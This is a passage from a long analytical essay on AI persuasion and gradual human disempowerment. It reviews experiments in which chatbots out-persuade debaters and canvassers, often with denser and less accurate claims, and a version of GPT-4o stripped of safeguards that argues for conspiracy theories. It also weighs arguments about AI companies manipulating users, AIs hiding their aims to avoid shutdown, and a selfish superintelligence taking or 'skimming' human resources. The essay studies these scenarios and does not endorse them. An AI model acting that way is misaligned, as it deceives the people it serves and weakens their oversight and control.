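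But the evidence against tailoring also weakens the argument from diversity. If a generic argument full of facts works about as well as a personal one, human differences may be less of an obstacle than they seem, and a persuader could do without personal data. The averages could still hide large differences between people. Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, found that some participants were more open to influence than others, including those who trusted language models more. A campaign might therefore persuade people who trust the models and leave everyone else's views unchanged, though more people could come to trust them as AI improves.

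Mercier thinks that if AI gains any advantage over existing persuaders, it will come from personal dialogue. His example is the philosopher Peter Singer, who would probably persuade many more of his readers if he could talk to each of them and answer their objections. But Mercier doubts whether people would spend the time talking to an AI.

People also don't need to share a reason to make the same choice. In the invented country, a retired farmer might enrol because he hates forms and a student because she needs the money. They could disagree about everything else, including whether the government should offer the service.

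### Learning to ignore a harmful source

Even if AI persuasion worked at first, it might stop working once people realised it had misled them. Mercier expects audiences to eventually notice and leave any source that makes dull or false stories compelling. Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, predicts the same of chatbots that someone has filled with invented facts. Simon and Altay cite evidence that people who see more persuasive advertising become more sceptical of it and remember it less well.

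A short warning can make people somewhat harder for an AI to persuade. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 participants, some of whom read a warning before an AI tried to persuade them. In one comparison, the warning reduced the effect by 1.8 points on a 100-point scale. The average change without a warning was 8.4 points across the experiments, so a reduction of that size leaves most of the effect. Telling people that an AI wrote the message may not help at all, judging by the title of another study, *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025).

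Rivals also resist attempts at mass persuasion. Some sceptics compare the competition for power to an efficient stock market, where a bargain disappears as soon as traders notice it. They argue that if there were an easy way to win over a nation, some party, church or company would already have used it, and its opponents would have found an answer. Mercier sees this in the history of American newspapers. A town's only paper could get away with printing something false, but once there were several, each had a reason to expose the others' mistakes.

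All of this depends on the harm appearing while people can still connect it with its source. After twelve years, a family that joined the household service at the start has had 144 good months. Laplace's rule, a simple formula for predicting from such a record, puts the chance of another good month at 145/146, or 99.3%. The family has reasoned well from its own experience, but that experience contains no information about the clerks who are no longer there.

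Rivals have the same difficulty. A newspaper gains readers by exposing a lie that matters to them today, and an opposition party gains votes from people who feel cheated. But a choice that has so far left everyone better off produces few such readers or voters, and the clerks who might have objected are long gone.

But a society can also learn from other countries' disasters. If one country adopts the service ten years before its neighbours, they can watch what happens and keep their clerks. The adaptation argument is therefore strongest when countries move at different speeds, and weakest when a cheap and popular AI service spreads everywhere within a few years.

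### What recent sceptics concede

Simon and Altay argue that AI's influence on election results in democracies has been exaggerated. Nearly half the world's population could vote in the 2023–2024 cycle, and the disaster that many people had predicted didn't happen. But they also cite a report from a group aligned with the US Democrats, which found that most campaign teams used AI for low-stakes jobs such as drafting emails and organising events. These elections are therefore weak evidence about what AI could do, because few campaigns tried it seriously.

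Simon and Altay concede that chatbots can change opinions on many subjects and can pick out true facts to support a dubious position. In a 2024 survey, only 27% of people trusted generative AI for political news, but they expect trust to grow as the systems become more accurate. They also do not rule out that an AI company might manipulate its own users, though they expect the public to notice all but the subtlest attempts. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the trusted-adviser argument is about subtle attempts.

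Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, accepts that conversational AI persuades people with dense, compelling arguments, and that some of the most persuasive models were among the least accurate, but he thinks it isn't close to swinging elections. He worries more that careless use of AI by governments, parties and news media will erode people's trust in them. Losing that trust would be a different harm from mass persuasion, but it could make mass persuasion easier, because auditors and newspapers can't effectively warn people who no longer trust them.

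Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, expect most people to keep consuming little political news and lasting changes in public opinion to remain difficult to produce at scale. They think AI will matter more by making content and surveillance cheaper for groups with few resources, and by letting states build their preferred narratives into the systems themselves. Much of the sceptical case does not apply to this second use, because a state that controls the assistant people already use does not need to compete for their attention.

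The sceptics' remaining objection is mostly about whether people would give an AI their attention without being paid. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found a much smaller but still detectable effect after five to ten months. But the researchers in the petition study paid people to talk to the AI, and Simon makes the same complaint about earlier work. Money is becoming less of an obstacle. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an estimate of $48 to $75 per voter persuaded by chatbot, against $100 by traditional methods, although traditional methods are still easier to expand.

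This objection is strong when an AI tries to argue about politics with people who have little interest in it, but much weaker when people already use the AI every day, without being paid, to ask about practical matters such as their rent or a rash.

### Results that would count against the sceptics

The strongest evidence against this case would come from a field experiment with unpaid people who use an AI assistant for their own purposes. Researchers could randomly give half of them a version that favours one side of a real but harmless decision, such as which of two equally good savings plans to join, and compare the two groups' choices six months later. Reliably detecting a shift from 50% to 52% would require roughly 10,000 people in each group. Even a shift that small would be hard to reconcile with Kalla and Broockman's estimate of zero, though it would fall far short of moving most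 of a population. Detecting a shift from 50% to 70% would require only about 100 people in each group, so if AI has effects that large, they should be easy to find.

Another experiment could test open vigilance directly. Some participants would use a reliable assistant for several months and then receive unsupported advice from it, while others would receive the same advice from an assistant they had just started using. Mercier's account is consistent with the first group being somewhat more trusting. It would be seriously weakened if long experience made people stop checking even when the advice went against their interests and they could easily have found that out.

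If the adaptation argument is right, people will rely less on an assistant after it has misled them, and a rival can undo much of its influence. To test this, researchers could tell users about a serious error their assistant made and track how often they follow its advice over the next year. They could also give people a second AI that argues the opposite case. If users went back to their old habits within weeks, or if the first AI's influence persisted despite a competent opponent, the sceptics' case would depend entirely on AI being bad at persuasion.

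## The case that accepting AI's advice and offers is mostly reasonable

An AI could be very persuasive and still do little harm, if most of what it persuades people to do is good for them. Optimists expect most of AI's influence to be of this kind. Some go further and argue that people could knowingly hand over a good deal of control to AI and be right to do it.

### Barnett's aristocrats

Matthew Barnett, who co-founded the automation company Mechanize, expects humans to lose control gradually, and he thinks most people will tolerate this because the benefits are so large. He doubts that anyone can build an AI whose aims match human wishes perfectly, so he expects people to settle for one that is slightly off but still very useful. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he predicts that AIs with aims of their own will mostly campaign for legal rights, take jobs and trade with people, and won't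 try to overthrow institutions by force. If he is right, people will see at least some of what they are giving up and accept the loss anyway.

Barnett's comparison with the aristocracy is meant to show that people could be right to accept AI's offers even if they lose power by doing so. Eighteenth-century aristocrats might have kept their class on top for a few more decades by obstructing industry. But they made decisions as individuals rather than as a class, and many of them gained from industrial reform, some by becoming industrialists themselves. Commenting on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Barnett objects that the word "disempowerment" doesn't distinguish a low standard of living from a world in which people receive less than 1% of all income but live very well.

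An invented example shows how people could grow richer while their share of wealth shrinks. Suppose people own 99% of the world's capital and AIs own 1%, human capital grows by 5% a year and AI capital by 10%, and everyone reinvests everything. After 99 years the AIs own half, and after another 99 the human share is down to 1%. But human wealth grows about 125-fold in the first 99 years alone. Ian Turner, who debated Barnett under Kulveit's paper, argued that if AIs manage capital better than people do, they should eventually own nearly all of it. Barnett can agree and still say that everyone is rich. His answer fails only if the prices of things people need, such as farmland, rise faster than people's wealth.

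British peers' probate records offer a partial test. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022) found that peers' wealth did not decline during the farming depression of the late nineteenth century, and declined seriously only from the Second World War. *The British aristocracy*, an article in The Conversation on the same research, reports that the average peer left more than £20 million in today's money in the early twentieth century, about £5 million after the war, and nearly £15 million in the decade after the 2008 financial crisis. These figures leave out family trusts, so the real fortunes were larger. Even at the low point, the average peer was among the richest 1% in Britain.

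Industrialisation did not ruin the peers, who became much poorer only after they had lost control of the state. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth* attributes the decline largely to postwar politics and taxation. This supports Barnett's claim that people can lose power and still live well, but it also suggests that they can do so only as long as those who now hold power allow it.

Britain is also a favourable example. Millidge notes in *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* that aristocracies fell violently in many countries. A commenter on the essay adds that England and Scotland had only 322 peers between them in 1707, while eighteenth-century Europe had perhaps three or four million nobles. Many British aristocrats may not have shared in the new wealth, either. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told Rob Wiblin that the English aristocrats could see what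 was happening and mostly had no part in it.

Property and legal standing protected the peers who did well. Barnett thinks the same things could protect people among AIs. He points out that any individual is already far weaker than the rest of humanity combined, yet most people don't live in fear of robbery, because the law protects them. Retired people live comfortably on what they own without working. Turner replied by asking whether chimpanzees could have set up a legal system that kept humans out of their forests.

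Unlike chimpanzees, who never had courts or contracts, people will write the first laws that AIs live under. That is an advantage, but it doesn't explain why AIs would keep those laws once they needed nothing from people. Industrialists had their own reasons to respect a duke's title to his land, since the same courts upheld their title to their factories. They also needed the same air and food as the duke, so they couldn't prosper in a country where dukes starved, but an AI might prosper in one where people starved.

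Barnett's second argument is moral. He says that AIs may have interests that matter in their own right, and that people should let them grow up and pursue their own goals, as they let their children. He objects to AIs seizing power by force but thinks a peaceful, lawful transfer could be good. Someone who accepts this has a reason to welcome a future in which humans have less power. But the argument doesn't show that the humans who agree to that future will be better off, as they should be if the choice is win-win.

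### Why a selfish AI might hold back

Barnett relies heavily on law. Henry Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, asks what would happen if no law could restrain the AI. His model has a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc, which humans own. It can buy the zinc or steal it. If a government can punish theft, and people lose less by punishing it than by tolerating it, the AI buys the zinc. Thompson then removes the government's power to punish and considers three cases.

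In one of them, several equally strong AIs each dominate a territory, and people can move part of their production from one to another. An AI that takes everything gets a large haul once, and then people leave. It may do better by skimming, which means taking little enough that they stay. Let S be what it gains by taking everything this year, T what it gains each year by skimming, and s what it gains each year after people have left. Let δ be the value it puts on a gain next year compared with the same gain now. It skims if

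δ ≥ (S − T) / (S − s).

If S is 100, T is 30 and s is 5, the threshold is 70/95, or about 0.74. An AI will leave people most of what they have if it values next year's zinc at 74% or more of this year's. This result holds only if rivals don't collude and people can leave. People must also notice that they are losing something, so the result gives little protection against an AI that skims without their knowledge.

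When a single AI rules everyone, people can't leave, but they produce little once they have lost everything. The same formula applies, with s now standing for that reduced output, and a patient AI taxes people instead of taking everything. Thompson expects a digital mind to be patient because it doesn't age and can be backed up. He also expects it to keep wanting human output because it would have better uses for its time than making goods such as zinc.

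That last assumption is doubtful. If the AI could replace the people on the land with robots, s would be whatever the robots produced. Suppose s is 40 instead of 5. Taking everything now would then yield 100 this year and 40 every year after, while taxing would yield 30 a year, so the AI would take everything no matter how patient it is.

In Thompson's bleakest case, an AI gets one chance to take from people and has no stake in what they do afterwards. People respond by producing only enough to live on and offering to make more if the AI pays in advance. The AI will pay if the purchase, discounted for the wait, is worth at least as much to it as leaving people alone. If the purchase is worth 50 and leaving them alone is worth 40, the AI must value later delivery at 80% or more of immediate delivery. This works only if people can hold back their work together and nothing they already have,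 including their land, is worth stealing.

The AI trades only in this case and in the one where a government can punish it. If it has rivals or is the sole ruler, it always prefers to take without giving anything in return. People get their best possible payoff in the case Thompson calls the bleakest, provided the AI is patient. He also applies the sole-ruler case to slavery, and notes that a patient owner would give slaves food, healthcare and education if that raised their output. The model is a serious argument that a selfish superintelligence might not destroy humanity, but a much weaker argument that people should accept what such an AI offers them.

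Salib and Goldstein (2026) are less optimistic than Thompson about what happens by default. They argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that under present law humans and AIs would probably be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does best by disabling or destroying the other, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace. They propose letting AIs own property, make contracts and sue for damages, as companies can. Each side could then make many small deals with the other and would lose future deals by attacking. They say these rights wouldn't rule out a catastrophic conflict.

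### Following a better-informed adviser

Most people will meet AI as an adviser long before they have to bargain with a superintelligence. Suppose a family in the invented country and the household service each judge whether the family qualifies for a benefit. The family is right 70% of the time, the service is right 95% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on about 32% of the questions, and the service will be right in 89% of those disagreements. A family that always insisted on its own view would lose money in most of those cases.

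The forum post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* applies this reasoning to governing. It argues that humans are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, so refusing to hand control to an AI that shared their aims could be a grave mistake. An honest AI could also help people look ahead. Barnett suggests asking AIs to predict how people might lose control and what would soften the effects.

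But the 95% figure comes from questions whose answers soon become known, because the benefits office either pays the claim or rejects it. Neither that figure nor the family's years of good service shows whether the country can safely close its offices. So a family can have good reason to follow the service's advice on benefits and tariffs but not on the closures.

### The cost of saying no

Refusing also causes losses, which are easy to overlook because nobody reports them. With ten million households enrolled, the service saves $12 billion and 600 million hours a year. If earlier hospital appointments also saved one life a year for every 100,000 households, a parliament that rejected the service would let 100 people a year die, and their families would probably never connect the deaths with the vote.

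In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) makes this argument for superintelligence as a whole. He points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and that a superintelligence might prevent most of these deaths by curing disease and ageing. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation and will certainly die without it. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, in which a player risks his life for little gain.

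In his simplest model, people now alive have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years. Suppose launching it has a probability x of killing everyone at once. Launching it then raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%.

That figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the break-even risk would be 33%. The model also compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom allows for delay, waiting is often better if safety research is making progress, though usually for less than ten years. He counts only people who are already alive, so his calculation leaves out the loss of all later generations.

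Critics in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that people care about more than how long they live. The reply was that the paper examines one moral perspective without claiming it is the correct one. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls rushing towards superintelligence abhorrent. He is 58, so by Bostrom's reasoning he should be among those who lose most by waiting.

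Bostrom's argument works best against people who treat refusal as safe. It is weaker when there are options between accepting and refusing. Unlike a patient deciding whether to have heart surgery, a country can accept in part, for example by adopting the household service while keeping some of its clerks.

### Blocking a choice that everyone wants

Suppose the parliament sees the danger and bans the service. Its members must then explain to ten million households why they can't have the $1,200 a year they asked for. They are in effect claiming to know those families' interests better than the families do, though they know very little about any one family's budget or working hours. Some of those who campaigned for the ban may have had personal reasons for wanting it, as the clerks certainly would. The fact that an AI persuaded people to want the service isn't enough to justify banning it.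 Advertisements and relatives also persuade people to want things, and parliaments don't usually ban those things for that reason.

The best reply is that people also have an interest in being able to change their minds. A family that signs up today would still like the option to cancel, which closing the offices removes. Suppose the parliament permits the service but also pays 500 clerks $80,000 a year each to keep their skills up to date. This costs $40 million a year, or $4 per household. Everyone can keep the service, and members of parliament only have to suppose that some families may later want something different, without claiming to know what is good for anyone.

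This interest has limits. Adults have children and emigrate, and a state that forbade every hard-to-reverse decision would be intolerable. Barnett could add that people often choose well without much foresight. In a discussion of whether to pause AI, he wrote that the people who took up farming knew less about the trade they were making than people know about AI today, and he doesn't think they made a bad trade. If families had heard all about the clerks and still preferred to save the $4, it would be hard to justify overruling them for their own good.

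Overruling the people who accept would be easier to justify for the good of others, because protecting someone from other people's decision isn't paternalism. A farmer who never enrolled loses his local office because his neighbours did enrol, and a child born in the tenth year had no say.

### What the optimists have to assume

The case for accepting AI's advice and offers depends on AI being honest, including about costs that nobody asks about. The forum post *Consider granting AIs freedom* argues that legal rights would help, because an AI that could negotiate openly for what it wanted would have less reason to deceive people. This seems right for an AI that hides its aims to avoid being shut down. But companies have had legal rights for a long time, and some of them still deceive their customers when it pays.

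They also have to assume that people keep some bargaining power. If Kulveit and co-authors are right that institutions have served people only because they needed people, each agreement that replaces human work weakens people's position in the next one. People could respond by training a rival AI that takes a smaller cut. Barnett expects them to try this and eventually decide that the remaining flaws are tolerable.

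Reversibility matters most, because it makes the other assumptions less important. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* asks whether people could deal with these problems as they emerge. In the invented country they could for several years, while there were still enough clerks who knew the work. A family that can leave easily doesn't need to be sure that the service is honest, because its losses are limited to the time before it discovers a problem. Once it can't leave, it needs the service to stay honest and competent for as long as the service runs. If the chance of that is 99% in any one year, and the years are independent, the chance over fifty years is about 61%.

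## How persuasive AI is in experiments

For years, experiments gave little evidence that AI could persuade people better than humans could. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarises a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 randomised experiments with 53,977 participants. AI and human communicators had about the same influence on people's perceptions, attitudes and behaviour, but AI had less influence on their stated intentions. Researchers have since tested newer chatbots against much stronger human persuaders, and the chatbots were more persuasive in written conversation.

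The most thorough comparison is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a set of four experiments by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, supported the research. The experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. A version from November 2026 adds a follow-up survey that measured how much of the effect remained months later.

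### The control conversation

In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on one of ten British policy issues, using scales from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text, typically for 14 minutes, with a partner who tried to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. The partner was either a person or an AI, and the researchers didn't tell participants which.

People's ratings can change for reasons other than their partner's arguments. Someone may read the question more carefully the second time, or answer more generously after a friendly chat. The researchers therefore had some participants discuss a non-political subject with an AI as a control. Suppose average agreement rises from 40 to 55 after persuasive conversations and from 40 to 42 after control conversations. The persuasive effect is then 13 percentage points (pp), because two of the 15 points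 would have occurred without the persuasion.

The 295 human persuaders ranged from randomly chosen members of the public to professionals. Some had won a four-round online persuasion tournament, and others had debated at world championships. Others were canvassers from a British fundraising firm who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. They received the issues a week in advance and earned £140 an hour, with cash prizes for the most persuasive. The AI models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, all instructed to persuade by providing information.

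### AI against debaters and canvassers

AI out-persuaded laypeople by 8.2 points, elite debaters by 6.0 and professional canvassers by 5.9. In the first two experiments, AI's average effect was 13.9 points compared with the control conversation. The canvassers' effect was 6.9 points, so AI's 5.9-point lead made it nearly twice as persuasive as they were. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group of persuaders.

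Hackenburg and colleagues found little sign of a few brilliant persuaders behind the human average. They estimated a separate effect for each of the 275 humans in the first two experiments. The best, a debater who had received extra coaching, reached 9.9 points, four points below the average for AI.

The experiment's design favoured AI in some ways, which could make its lead over humans look too large. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human conversations, but a real campaigner would have paragraphs ready to paste. The human persuaders also couldn't type while they waited for a reply. They were strangers to the people they were trying to persuade, and the groups that the researchers set out to test didn't include experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians. None of this affects the 13.9 points, which come from the comparison with the control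 conversation.

### Speed, length and claim density

The debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds over each one. AI wrote 294 words and replied in under a second. To find out whether speed and length explained AI's lead, the researchers had some participants talk to an AI that waited about 92 seconds before each reply and wrote about 55 words. They also gave the debaters a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI, review their earlier conversations and see what AI would have written at key moments. The coached debaters and the slowed AI tied, with a difference of 0.0 points and a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to +1.6. At full speed, AI still beat the coached debaters by 4.1 points.

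Hackenburg and colleagues attribute this to claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation. AI made about 37 at full speed and about 12 when slowed. Across 13 groups of conversations, claim density accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and it predicted the results of both human and AI persuaders. After adjusting for it, the researchers could no longer detect a difference between humans and AI. Participants' ratings fit this explanation. They rated the slowed AI about 12 points lower for the strength of its arguments and for how much they learned from it, but only six or seven points lower for how much they enjoyed the chat or felt understood.

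The evidence that claim density persuades people is good but indirect, because slowing the AI also changed the length of its replies and the number of claims it made. Long replies might also persuade people by leaving them too little time to think of objections. But length alone is an unlikely explanation, since the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did.

If the number of claims is what matters, each extra claim seems to add less than the one before. Going from 12 claims to 37, about 1.6 doublings, came with 4.2 more points, or roughly 2.6 points per doubling. At that rate, AI would need more than 500 claims per conversation to gain another ten points, and nobody could read that many in 14 minutes. This extrapolation from two groups is crude, but it suggests that chatbots have already gained much of what they can by making more claims, and that an AI would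 need some other way to become far more influential, such as advising the same person for years.

The participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. Their feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. These results fit poorly with Mercier's view that people mostly keep their existing opinion when they can't check what they hear. He could reply that a wrong answer about policy in a paid survey has no consequences for the participant, and that people would be more careful if their own money or health were at stake.

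### What makes one AI more persuasive than another

An earlier study from the UK AI Security Institute and several universities, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, compared 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. It was designed to separate the effects of different factors that could make a chatbot more persuasive.

| Change to the AI | Extra persuasion, in points |
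|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Sending the most promising of at least 12 draft replies (openly available models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of a basic instruction to persuade | 2.3 |
| Personal information about the user | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size but were trained differently after the initial, most expensive stage. By the study's estimates, this later training made more difference to persuasion than a hundredfold increase in computing power would.

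The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 draft replies and sent the one predicted to change it most. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small and openly available model, from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. A group without much money could therefore build a chatbot as persuasive as a leading company's product from the year before. The same method added only about 0.6 points to the effect of the leading companies' models, perhaps because their draft replies were too similar for the choice to matter.

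The study estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would have an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. In the 2026 experiments, newer models had an average effect of 13.9 points. The comparison is loose because the issues and methods differed, but it doesn't suggest a large increase in persuasiveness between model generations.

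The AI's claims tended to be less accurate when it was more persuasive. The researchers checked 466,769 claims and rated 81% of them accurate. In the most persuasive combinations, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% when it was given other instructions.

The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one large model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth", David Rand, who worked on the study, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. A model that has to produce dozens of claims in a few minutes probably runs out of well-supported ones and adds others that merely sound right.

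The finding about personal information fits other work on tailored messages. Studies disagree more about whether conversation itself adds to persuasion. In the UK study, a chat was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interaction nor tailoring was clearly more persuasive than a generic message. The two results may be compatible, because the advantage of conversation in the UK study was only about three to four points, which a smaller experiment could easily miss.

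### Conspiracy theories, for and against

If people can't tell true claims from false ones, an AI should be able to talk them into a falsehood about as easily as out of it. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the team's paper on GPT-4o, reports four experiments on this with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about, and an AI then argued for or against it. With a version of GPT-4o that had lost nearly all its safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it, a difference in size that could easily be chance. The ordinary GPT-4o produced similar effects in both directions.

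Arguing for the truth did have some advantages. Of the people who heard arguments against a theory, 16% changed their belief by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments in favour. The false beliefs were also easy to correct. After the AI had argued for a theory, the researchers told participants that it had misled them, and a second AI conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief then fell by 19.2 points, to almost six points below its level before the experiment.

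The researchers knew exactly which claims were false and corrected them within minutes, but a deceived population might wait years for a correction. Participants who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory also trusted AI more afterwards, and their trust rose slightly more than that of participants who had heard the case against one. They had no reason to look for a correction until someone told them that they had heard false claims.

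In another experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Its effect when arguing for conspiracy theories fell from 11.9 points to 4.6, while its effect when arguing against them hardly changed. Part of the fall came from conversations in which GPT-4o failed to argue for the conspiracy theory and often argued against it instead. In the other conversations, it still persuaded some people by emphasising suggestive facts and leaving out their context.

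This is direct evidence for the worry about selective use of true facts. Selected true facts persuaded people, but considerably less well than selected true facts combined with false claims. Conspiracy theories are a hard test, however, because about nine in ten of those participants chose were false, so few true facts supported them. The invented household service has hundreds of true facts in its favour, such as the hours it saves, the claims it has won and the cheaper tariffs, so a rule against false statements would restrain its promoters much less.

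### Votes, petitions and donations

People don't always act on a change of belief. In their fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues had participants write a mock social media post about their conspiracy theory and say how likely they would be to share it. After AI argued against a theory, the share of people willing to post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points. After AI argued for a theory, that share rose by at most nine points, depending on the model, and the rise was not statistically reliable. People seem to be more careful about what they repeat in public than about what they come to suspect privately.

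*Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested AI persuasion on elections, a subject where opinions are unusually firm. The study randomly assigned people in the United States, Canada and Poland to talk with an AI that supported one of the two leading candidates in a national election. According to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*, the AI was instructed to be respectful and rely on facts, and it had more effect on people who opposed its candidate than on those who already agreed. The website The Doctor Will See You Now reports that opponents shifted by about 1.5 to 4 points in the United States and about ten points in Canada and Poland.

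Rand, also a senior author of this study, told Scientific American that the findings go against the common view that it is exceedingly difficult to change people's minds about politics. The effects are larger than those video advertisements usually have. But Kalla and Broockman's estimate of zero came from real elections, while Lin and colleagues measured preferences in a controlled experiment. Participants also knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). A chat with an AI that argues for one side could shift preferences by a few points and still have no effect on election day.

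*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports two experiments that measured a real action, signing a petition. They involved 14,779 British adults and eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website, entered their name and email address and agreed to receive updates. A persuasive chat with an AI raised the share who did so by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

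Surprisingly, how much the AI changed people's opinions didn't predict how much it increased petition signing. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and type of conversation, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies. These figures are imprecise because there were so few combinations to compare, and even a true correlation of 0.5 would be compatible with the first. Better evidence that the two effects differ is that, of the eight strategies, presenting facts about the issue increased people's support for a petition the most and their willingness to sign it the least. It raised signing by 16.2 points, while a mixture of all the strategies raised it by 23.7.

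AI changed opinions mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already had. Getting supporters to act matters more than changing opinions when the choice is a win-win, because most people like such a choice as soon as they hear about it. Families in the invented country can see the point of saving $1,200 a year without being given 37 facts, but they need help filling in the form.

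In their final experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain what a donation would achieve, increased the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with the control conversation. The canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence. AI persuaded more people to give something, and those who gave also gave more.

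The canvassers' defeat is striking because it was on their own subject, although they had to type to people they would normally speak to. Participants were also giving from a bonus they had only just received. Giving away 21 pence of it doesn't show that someone would agree to a monthly payment, let alone let an AI manage the family's finances.

### Ten months later

In September 2026, the researchers contacted the participants again. Among the 2,782 who answered the policy questions a second time, 5 to 10 months after their conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after the first, and neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave. The researchers registered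 plans in advance for the main experiments but not for the follow-up, so the follow-up deserves slightly less weight.

A sceptic could say this is close to what research on campaigns would predict. About six-sevenths of the effect disappeared, and a shift of 1.9 points would not get most of a country to enrol in anything. But the effect came from brief chats that people had little reason to remember. Because some of it lasted so long, it is harder to argue that participants had only been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear.

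The fading also seems to slow down. In the UK study of 19 models, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect was left after a month. If the effect kept shrinking by 60% a month, only about 0.01% would be left after ten months, but Hackenburg and colleagues found about 14%. The figures come from different models and different issues, so they may not be comparable. But they suggest that either a minority of people change their minds for good or many people keep a small part of the change.

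Hackenburg and colleagues leave open what would happen if people had such conversations repeatedly. Suppose one chat a month adds 13 points, and 40% of the accumulated effect survives until the next. The total shift in the person's opinion would stop growing after a few months, levelling off at about 22 points just after each chat and about 9 points just before the next. It would last as long as the chats continued. The real effect could be weaker if people got bored with the arguments, or stronger if each chat made them trust the AI more. It is a separate question whether such effects on individuals would add up across a whole population.

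### Trusted advisers and serious decisions

The AI in these experiments spent minutes with each person, while the trusted-adviser argument is about an AI that has had years with them. There is little experimental evidence on how much difference the extra time makes.

Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade, by about 5 points for each standard deviation of trust, but frequent users of AI were harder to persuade, by about 4. Long use could therefore make people easier to persuade if it mainly builds trust, or more resistant, as Mercier would expect, if it mainly teaches them how AI goes wrong. We can't tell which from this finding, because people who were sceptical to begin with may have used AI in a different way.

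Damage to an AI's reputation seems to make it less persuasive. In the study *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to persuade people of the consensus view of academic economists on questions that many people get wrong. People who thought the model was politically biased were less open to its arguments. This is reassuring if biased systems get a reputation for bias, but less so if a system argues for something that no party opposes.

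Charm may persuade people less than trust does, at least within one conversation. In *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), 616 people talked aloud with an AI about the merits of feminism. The AI was ingratiating with nearly everyone, which affected how they experienced the conversation but wasn't associated with any change in their opinions. An AI that people enjoy talking to could still gain influence because they come back to it.

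Researchers have started to vary an adviser's track record. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants made decisions with advice from a human or an AI. The adviser was helpful either throughout or only some of the time, and participants received feedback along the way. This is closer to relying on a trusted adviser than debating a stranger is, but the session took only about 40 minutes, while a family in the invented country would have relied on its service for twelve years.

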